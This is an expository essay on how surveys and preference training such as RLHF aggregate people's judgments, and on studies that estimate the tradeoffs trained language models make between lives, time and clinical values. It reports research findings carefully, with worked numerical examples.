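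In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked them why. Others said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgment. The changes of mind look like learning, while the requests for information suggest that a forced choice can record a preference before the person has one. Survey designers could let people answer "neither", since laboratory experiments show that many people use such an option when they have it. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent respondent can alternate between patients and still be following a stable strategy, but they add that the patients themselves won't be indifferent.

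Combining many people's answers reduces noise. In one of the divisive cases, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that because people's answers are unstable, it is hard to be certain that A is really preferred. With a million respondents, random slips would barely affect such a figure. But as with the votes in the two towns, a larger sample can't show whether a near-even split comes from disagreement or from shared indecision.

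### Whose judgments, and about which features

The case for asking the public is that it pays for transplants and supplies the donors. But website visitors and paid online workers are not a representative sample of it. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Experts can tell respondents how dangerous a skin cancer in remission is, but medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Patients know most about what waiting is like, but each of them also has an interest in the result. A mixed group like the one in Pittsburgh seems the best of these options, provided someone can defend how many seats each side gets.

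How much the choice of panel matters depends on how people disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reanalyzed data on driving dilemmas, kidney patients and food donations. In the driving data, people wanted to weight features in opposite directions. In the other two, they mostly agreed on the direction but differed over how strongly each feature should count. Changing the panel is therefore more likely to reverse decisions about crashes than about kidneys or food. The paper measures how well each algorithm satisfies the participants' preferences, so for kidneys it counts the satisfaction of survey respondents, but not that of a patient who loses a transplant.

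Designers also decide what respondents can express. Moral Machine described victims by gender, profession and fitness, and Noothigattu and colleagues admit that using such features to decide who lives may be contentious. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race is also an ethical choice by the designers, so the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately nor rest on ethical principles. Omitting race is surely right, but the justification has to come from outside the survey.

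Respondents never judged some of the most important tradeoffs. The kidney study always ranked more transplants above fewer and used the public's judgments only to break ties. Moral Machine left out probabilities and degrees of harm, so its data cannot be used to determine how much risk is acceptable for a faster trip. Wang cites the view that the real ethical issue with self-driving cars is how ordinary driving distributes risk. Even with a perfect model of the public's answers, engineers would still have to decide how to weigh risk against travel time.

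### Public weights against hidden ones

Supporters of these systems can reply that the alternative is worse. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees already set the weights in most kidney exchanges, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. A weight estimated from public answers has a known origin, and anyone can object to it and ask for a new survey. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly argue that although their own method gives power to whoever sets its weights and limits, designers already make such choices implicitly, and stating them lets people contest them. Their method doesn't settle who should make these choices, which is a question of governance.

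This is a good argument for publishing weights, but it supports surveys less directly. A committee can also publish its weights and revise them after objections, as the American transplant network does with its lung score. A survey adds the claim that the weights belong to the public, and the strength of that claim depends on who was asked, which features they saw and how consistent their answers were. As a modest safeguard, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people again on different days before basing a policy on their answers, when the stakes are high and the questions hard. Noothigattu and colleagues would also let designers add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote decides only the cases those principles leave open. That would limit the damage from a poor survey, though people would still have to agree on the principles.

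## What preference training of language models aggregates

Chatbot developers also use the Bradley-Terry model, which turned judgments about kidney patients into scores, but on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers, the model turns their choices into scores, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. Answers differ in accuracy, caution, warmth, length and much else, so the scores imply how much of one good is worth giving up for another. These tradeoffs depend on people's choices, but also on the voting rule implicit in the fitting procedure, the mix of answers in the data, and who is asked to compare them.

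### From labels to a trained model

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its usual steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, called a labeler, picks the better one. Labelers do this for many prompts.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the labelers' choices.
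3. Developers train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

In the second step, the Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the formula from the kidney study with each patient's score *p* written as $e^r$. Only differences in $r$ affect its predictions. If A's $r$ is one point higher than B's, the formula predicts that 73% of labels will favor A, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

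In the ideal case, the third step multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors higher scores. Suppose the model was equally likely to give A or B, and A scores one point more. With β at 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. With β at 5, it becomes 148 times as likely, so a small lead in score can nearly eliminate the other answer.

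A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat DPO and training with a reward model as equivalent in their idealized setting. Both methods fit a single set of scores to everyone's labels, as if the labels all came from one person, a "mythical" user in the paper's terms, who sometimes made mistakes.

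### The hidden Borda count

When labelers disagree, the mythical user's ranking has to come from some voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the rule is Borda counting, a result with older roots in statistics. An answer's Borda score here is its average rate of being preferred to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally many for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In outline:

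1. At the best fit, no small change in the score of an answer A improves the fit, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to *r(A)* is zero.
2. Working out that derivative shows that A's actual average win rate equals the average win rate that the scores predict for it:

$$\text{Borda}(A) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(z))}}$$

3. Here *z* runs over all the answers, and A's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is then the same function of the score for every answer, and it rises as the score rises.
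4. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Sometimes no best fit exists, because an answer that always wins would need an infinite score. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order of the answers.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

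| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although most labelers prefer A to B. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.54 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of labels will favor B over A, but the true share is 40%. If the language model started out equally likely to give each answer, training with β = 10 would make it answer B about 95% of the time.

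B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of labelers rank A last. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda counting favors broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, which critics say rewards blandness. But B wins only because C was an option. If no labeler had seen C, A would have won by 60% to 40%, so the rule violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. The rule also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 0.4 and A would win.

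Few developers chose Borda counting deliberately. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training can amount to Borda counting even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

A routine step in preparing the data can change the aggregation rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the labels for each pair of answers to the majority's choice. Fitting scores to these majority labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first, although no labeler has changed their mind. But Copeland's rule counts a 51% majority as much as a unanimous one, and all three answers would tie if the labelers were Ines, Karl and Lena, whose majority preferences form a circle.

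### What a label leaves out

A label records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students with low incomes. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 50 units. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 9.2 units, but in 80% of the labels the preferred answer leaves it out.

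This example assumes that we can compare one student's units with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind, however many it has. They also show that the rewards do rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because a minority has much more at stake in one answer than in the others.

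Labels also don't show the difference between the two towns discussed earlier, one undecided and the other divided. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each labeler makes one comparison, an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences both give each answer half the labels. A labeler with a preferential gap, say between a blunt answer and a kinder but vaguer one, also has to pick one, and a reward model that gives each answer a single number can't represent the gap.

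### Tradeoffs between prompts

Even if everyone agreed on which answer in each pair was better, the labels would not settle some tradeoffs. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B gives slightly better answers on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three labels, although model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

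Their theorem says that no training method that uses only such labels can always find the best available model. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model has the better answer to one, and the second has the better answer to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better in each case, but disagree about which prompt matters more. One therefore prefers the first model overall, and the other prefers the second.
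3. Both developers would give exactly the same labels.
4. A training method that sees only the labels must select the same model for both of them, so it selects the wrong one for one of them.

The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it applies even when there are no differing views to aggregate. It has the same structure as the problem with objective lists, which specify which goods count but not how much each one counts.

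RLHF does give answers numerical scores, but as with the kidney scores, it infers them from how consistently people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the formula treats correcting either one as an equally large improvement. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate how often people would choose each answer by generalizing from similar pairs.

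The researchers followed 100 validation examples through an ordinary DPO run to see whether training makes such tradeoffs. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started, meaning that the model moved away from the labeler's choice. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, and some of these examples may have been unlike the training data. Still, training improved the fit on some prompts and worsened it on others, without any information about which prompts mattered more.

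### Asking for amounts

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and published them as CardinalPrefs. The labelers reported that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only picking an answer. One labeler put a value of 6.34 on getting an explanation of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. A somewhat more formal and informative explanation of the phrase "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

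The researchers then adapted DPO to use the amounts. Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 such cases, training on amounts favored the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about tradeoffs that the plain labels lack.

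The evidence from full training runs is weaker. The researchers trained a small language model on CardinalPrefs both ways and checked how often it favored the answer that people had preferred in new pairs:

| | Ordinary labels | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
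| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Another language model sorted the pairs into substance and style. Training on amounts hardly changed how many preferences the model satisfied, but it satisfied more of those with larger amounts and fewer of those about style, which is what the method should do. A coin toss would score about 50%, so neither version had learned much. The results also varied a lot with how closely training kept the model to its starting point. The figures in the first row were 50% and 65% with a looser constraint, and both were 34% with a tighter one.

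### Complete preferences, linear in money

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that with enough willingness-to-pay data, their method always selects the most preferred model. They assume that the developer's preferences over models are complete, and that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

The experiments on hard choices cast doubt on completeness. A labeler with no settled price for a kinder answer still has to enter a number. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeler might need weeks to decide which of two whole chatbots they prefer. Some people might have no preference even then, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

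Linearity in money is reasonable for one person and small sums, since spending another dollar hardly changes what a dollar is worth to them. It is much less plausible for the most serious mistakes. In the medical example, 500 stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each would make up for one dangerous error. Many labelers would reject that trade, but the survey doesn't include it. A labeler earning the average pay of about $15 an hour also can't offer much for a correction that might save a life. The payments were hypothetical, and in health surveys the amounts people state rise far less than proportionally with the benefit. These problems would tend to shrink the measured value of the largest improvements relative to the small ones. The labelers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and a healthy person may not pay much for good advice about an illness.

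Combining the five labelers' amounts requires a further choice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's answers are equally spread out. They describe this as calibration, but like the 0-to-1 scale for the clinic and the rebate, it determines how much each person counts. The researchers say they have no aggregation problem because they aim to satisfy the developer's preferences. In that case, the labelers' amounts are useful only to the extent that they match the developer's, and the labelers agreed even with one another only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

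Other researchers look for strength of preference in information that is easier to collect. Some datasets let labelers say that one answer is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that training has used these grades in improvised ways, without a principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. It proposes estimating the spacing between the grades from the data, and its models predict a new label to within one grade about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a labeler takes to answer, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are quicker and some texts are harder, the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one labeler's answers. In tests on artificial data, it matched the standard method's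 performance with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

*GOPO* (2026) trains the language model on the order of the rewards and ignores their sizes, so it doesn't rely on sizes that the labels can't support. But a medical correction and a spelling correction may each move an answer up by one place, so the order alone doesn't show which correction is more important.

### Near-duplicate answers

In the example with 60% and 40%, everyone ranks C just below B, so C could be a copy of B with a typo. Adding that copy raises B's Borda score from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves A's at 0.6, so B wins. If we then add three paraphrases of A that labelers can't tell apart from it, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52, so A wins again. The winner depends on how many versions of each answer are in the data. Language models usually write the answers, so that number depends more on what the model tends to generate than on anyone's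 preferences.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates. To demonstrate this, they used a language model to write responses to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to imitate three types of labeler, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, descriptions that mentioned romance got the highest average reward. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions that mentioned art got the highest.

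Procaccia and colleagues' fix weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so two near-copies split the weight that one answer would get. With these weights, the rewards in the Paris test stayed about the same when the copies were added. They stress that a single test with simulated labelers doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

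The weights depend on a measure of distance between answers, which Halpern and colleagues note the designer must now choose. "Take one tablet a day" and "take ten tablets a day" differ by one word. If the measure treats them as near-copies, the method will split one weight between good advice and a possible overdose. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that people's preferences change only gradually with distance, and a designer would have to check that this assumption holds.

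### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, Borda counting ranks it higher. A reward model may not, because it scores every answer with the same parameters and so can't give each one an arbitrary score. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that a reward model which adds up weighted features can rank an answer below another that everyone likes less.

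Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example involving just one person. Here is a version with numbers, in which the labeler gives detail a weight of 0.1 and safety a weight of 1:

| | Detail | Safety | Labeler's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

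The labeler prefers answer 3 to answer 2 because answer 3 is slightly safer. Suppose the reward model's two weights are limited in size, so that more weight on one feature means less on the other. Two of the three comparisons involve a big difference in detail, so the model fits the labels best by putting nearly all its weight on detail. It then scores answer 2 above answer 3. The labeler cares ten times as much about safety as about detail, but the reward model has learned almost the reverse because the pairs in the data differ mainly in detail.

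This example limits the weights by assumption. With several labelers, disagreement can have a similar effect, because a reward model that gives one answer in a disputed comparison a very high probability of being preferred poorly fits the choices of labelers who preferred the other. Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. An answer that is both more helpful and less toxic than another can then get a lower reward.

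Making a reward model more flexible doesn't guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail to do so with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width, provided their parameters are bounded. Their solution is to change the comparison data. A reward model with weighted features respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ, the comparisons cover every possible direction of difference between answers uniformly, and all the differences have the same size. Covering the directions uniformly isn't enough if the sizes vary.

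Real conversations are far less uniform than this, so the result is more a guide to collecting data than a guarantee. The failure examples use carefully placed answers, so they show that a reward model can contradict a preference everyone shares, but not how often this happens in large reward models.

### How much welfare sparse comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by average utility. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that utilities can be compared between people. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 5 could leave users with as little as a fifth of the best achievable average.

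The result depends on how reliably people pick the answer they like better, which is measured by a parameter η. When η is 10, someone who likes A better by 0.2 picks it 88% of the time. At a difference of 0.5, they pick it more than 99% of the time, so someone with twice as much at stake, a difference of 1, gives almost the same labels.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, or 5 in this example. Borda counting's distortion can be about twice as high when η is large. RLHF also limits how far the model may move from its starting point, which can make its distortion grow exponentially with η. If developers choose pairs in a way that makes the two answers in a pair depend on each other, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded.

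An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about η/2. It searches for a way of answering, possibly random, that would win at least half the labels against any other way of answering, and it doesn't compute a reward for each answer. In the example with 60% and 40%, it would always answer A. If Ines, Karl and Lena were the labelers, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time, which reflects the circle of majorities. But it can't distinguish the undecided town from the divided one either, because it uses the same labels.

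These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A designer could then maximize whatever combination of the types' utilities seemed fair.

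### Who sets the weights

The makeup of the labeling pool largely determines how much weight each group's preferences get. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and the prompts in use resemble those in training, RLHF has the same average effect on each person as a lottery. For each prompt, the lottery picks a labeler at random and follows their choice. A group that supplies 80% of the labels therefore gets its way in 80% of the draws. Hiring can give this group four times the influence of everyone else combined without anyone deciding that the group deserves it.

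The lottery can leave people worse off than choosing between answers at random would. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it did so for some of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, as did maximizing the total of everyone's utilities. Their alternative maximizes that total while keeping each person's utility at or above a floor. Average utility falls as the floor rises, mostly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people lowers it.

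Developers also set how much one good counts against another when they mix datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. They tested the models on ordinary requests and on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
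|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model trades helpfulness against safety at some rate, but no labeler in this dataset had compared the two, because each judged one good at a time. The rate came from Borda counting and the number of labels of each kind in the dataset, so the researchers could change it without collecting new judgments. They chose a different rate, which is probably better, by training a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judging answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the share of harmful preferences to 13.4% and left agreement about helpfulness at 66.2%.

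Preference training is best justified when labelers see a whole tradeoff within one pair of answers, mostly agree about it, and come from the population that the system will serve. If nearly all of them prefer a correct answer to a friendlier wrong one, a reward model that learns this is following their preferences. Tradeoffs between different prompts, different people or separately labeled goods have less support, because the labels contain little or no information about how much weight to give each side. Training still sets an exchange rate for these tradeoffs, and the developer who chose the prompts, the labelers and the mix of data has more influence over it than any labeler does.

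## How trained language models trade one good for another

Researchers estimate the rates at which a trained chatbot trades one good for another from its answers, because no document lists them. They give the model many choices, much as economists do with people, and fit weights or utilities to the results. These studies show that models choose in regular patterns. They provide weaker evidence that a model has a single, stable rate between two goods, or that the rate came from the people whose preferences were used in training.

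### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated exchange rates in four steps:

1. They described two outcomes to a model, such as different numbers of lives saved in two countries, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.
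2. They fitted a utility to each outcome, so that outcomes the model chose more often scored higher.
3. For each good X, they drew a curve through the utilities of different quantities N, using the formula $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$. They left out goods that the curve fitted badly.
4. They looked for quantities of two goods that had the same utility.

In the second step, each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean, and its variance measures by how much. Let *d* be the mean for outcome x minus the mean for outcome y, and let *s* be the square root of their two variances added together. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is then

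$$\Phi(d/s)$$

The function Φ turns the ratio into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, and a ratio of 1 gives 84%.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for two countries, and that *b* is 0 for the first and 1.15 for the second. One life in the second country then has a utility of 1.15. About ten lives in the first country have the same utility, since 0.5 × ln 10 is about 1.15, so the exchange rate is about ten to one.

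Measured this way, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued one atheist life at about ten Christian lives.

These rates depend on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives as well as on how it ranks the countries. If *a* were 2 instead of 0.5 in the example, the same gap between the countries would give a rate of only 1.8 to one. A rate of ten to one may therefore come from a modest preference between countries and a weak response to the number of lives. People in the Ghana and Kenya survey also responded weakly to the size of a risk, which distorted the value of a life in a similar way.

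Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions, relabeled the options or added long software logs to the prompt. These checks compared utilities across whole lists of outcomes. Utilities can correlate highly across a varied list even if the exchange rate between two similar goods has large errors.

### The price of an hour's wait

An assistant that manages someone's appointments faces more ordinary tradeoffs. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they made all decisions for a user, then offered the user money in return for some discomfort. The researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000, asked each question five times, and estimated the payment at which a model would accept half the time.

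| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

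Parts of this table make sense. Five of the six models required a higher payment for a delayed meal than for a delayed appointment, and most switched fairly abruptly from refusing to accepting. But the price of the same hour varied by a factor of about 55 across models. Every model also undervalued or refused free money in at least one scenario, for instance by refusing €1,000 for no wait. Some refused exactly €10 or €100 but accepted slightly smaller payments.

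Small changes in wording also changed the prices. GPT-4o's price for an hour of the user's time fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user wrote in the first person. Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when it had to reason before answering, and rose to €31.98 when the appointment was with a family doctor. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, €6.14 in French and over €1,000 in Chinese. So a sharp switching point for one version of a question doesn't show that the model has a stable price for the user's time.

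The prompts also left out how much the user minded waiting. People who hand such decisions to an assistant presumably want it to use their own rate, but none of these prices was based on a user's rate. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current models, but the same test would work on any assistant.

Similar problems appear with other goods. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much language models would pay for features such as a view or a higher floor. With prices in US dollars, one run of a Llama model implied that the model would pay to be on a lower floor.

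### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studies medical decisions in which two recommendations are both reasonable but favor different values. It uses four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). These principles often conflict, and the framework deliberately leaves them unranked.

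A language model drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of them and kept 50. Each case has tags for the values that each option promotes or violates. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient is tagged as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered every case once. Neither group saw the tags.

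To infer weights, the researchers scored an option +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it violates and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted the second option's scores from the first's to get a difference Δ for each value, and fitted the weights *w* in

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w_A \Delta_A + w_B \Delta_B + w_N \Delta_N + w_J \Delta_J$$

where *p* is the share of answers that favor the first option. Suppose the alternative to holding the patient is neutral on all four values. With weights of 1.5 on autonomy, 1 on beneficence, 0.8 on nonmaleficence and 0.5 on justice, the right-hand side is −1.5 + 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the equation predicts that 45% of answers will favor the hold. If the weight on autonomy fell to 1, the share would rise to 57%. By comparing many cases with different conflicts, the researchers could estimate all four weights at once.

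Autonomy got 43.7% of the total weight in the physicians' pooled answers, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the distance from the pooled result that covered 95% of individual physicians. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

The shares, however, are not exchange rates. As *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the exchange rates unchanged. But it changes the shares. If autonomy has a weight of 1 and each other value 0.5, Chandak and colleagues' formula gives autonomy 69%. Doubling every weight raises that to 94%, although autonomy still counts for exactly twice as much as each other value. The second set of weights differs only in describing less random choices.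 A model that nearly always repeats its answers can therefore get a more lopsided profile than a divided panel of physicians with the same exchange rates.

The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. On average, the models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

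This shows that a model's repeated answers are a poor guide to how divided the profession is. A patient who asks the model again gets the same recommendation, even though a second doctor might give a different one. The written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a patient might at least learn what the choice involved. The study doesn't show that a model is more decisive than a doctor, because it compares one model asked ten times with 25 physicians who each answered each case once. The same doctor, asked ten times, might also have repeated the same answer.

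The weights are less certain than the answers because they depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, any two agreed on average only 59% of the time. With the new tags, six of the twelve models kept the same top value, and only two ranked all four values in the same order as before. The comparison with physicians changed less, since mostly the same models were closest to the panel and furthest from it. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centers.

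### Several orderings in one model

Chandak and colleagues fit one set of weights to each model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ordering of the options, plus random noise, can explain a model's choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair from four lists of 50 items, with four wordings and both orders. They judged which joke was funnier, whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

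The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. With rates of 60% and 70%, for example, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Choices follow this rule whenever each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise of the same kind.

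1. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choices fell short of the rule, averaged over groups of three items.
2. They simulated how large the shortfall would be if one ordering and noise produced the choices.
3. The actual shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task.
4. They repeated the test separately for each wording and order of presentation, and the violations remained.

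The violations have some structure, but the rule can fail even when there is only one ordering of mean utilities. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 4, 0.01 and 0.01. The model will then pick B over C almost always and A over B 60% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule.

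Preference cycles are harder to attribute to noise. The model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking of the three produces these choices, even with unequal noise of this kind.

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a model switches between several consistent orderings. If it followed the rankings of Ines, Karl and Lena a third of the time each, it would choose health over income, income over leisure and leisure over health, each two-thirds of the time. They fitted a mixture of this kind:

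$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model follows ordering *k*, $\theta_{ik}$ is item *i*'s score in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the choice is a coin toss. When the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The mixture helped most with the driving dilemmas and the half-lives.

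The number of orderings varied widely by model and by topic. Gemma 4 31B had one on the driving dilemmas but about three on jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of nearly five on the driving dilemmas. Human answers to the driving dilemmas also split. The largest group, 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while 26% protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's ordering resembled only the first group's, so a designer who wanted to represent both groups would need a source other than this model.

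A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models had more than one ordering for city populations, which have a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in some orderings and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and some of the apparent disagreement within models about lives may be confusion too. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like separate orderings, and that they have no independent evidence of the orderings inside the models. The test also detected violations where the mixture found only one ordering, so the mixture can't explain all the violations.

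Mazeika and colleagues reported that preference cycles fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' result, because choice rates can break their stricter rule without forming a cycle. Many comparisons are also easy when the options include both a free kayak and an asteroid strike.

### Whether forced choice creates the weights

Most of these studies require a model to prefer one option over another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much this requirement affects GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favored some of 11 countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had five points, including a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

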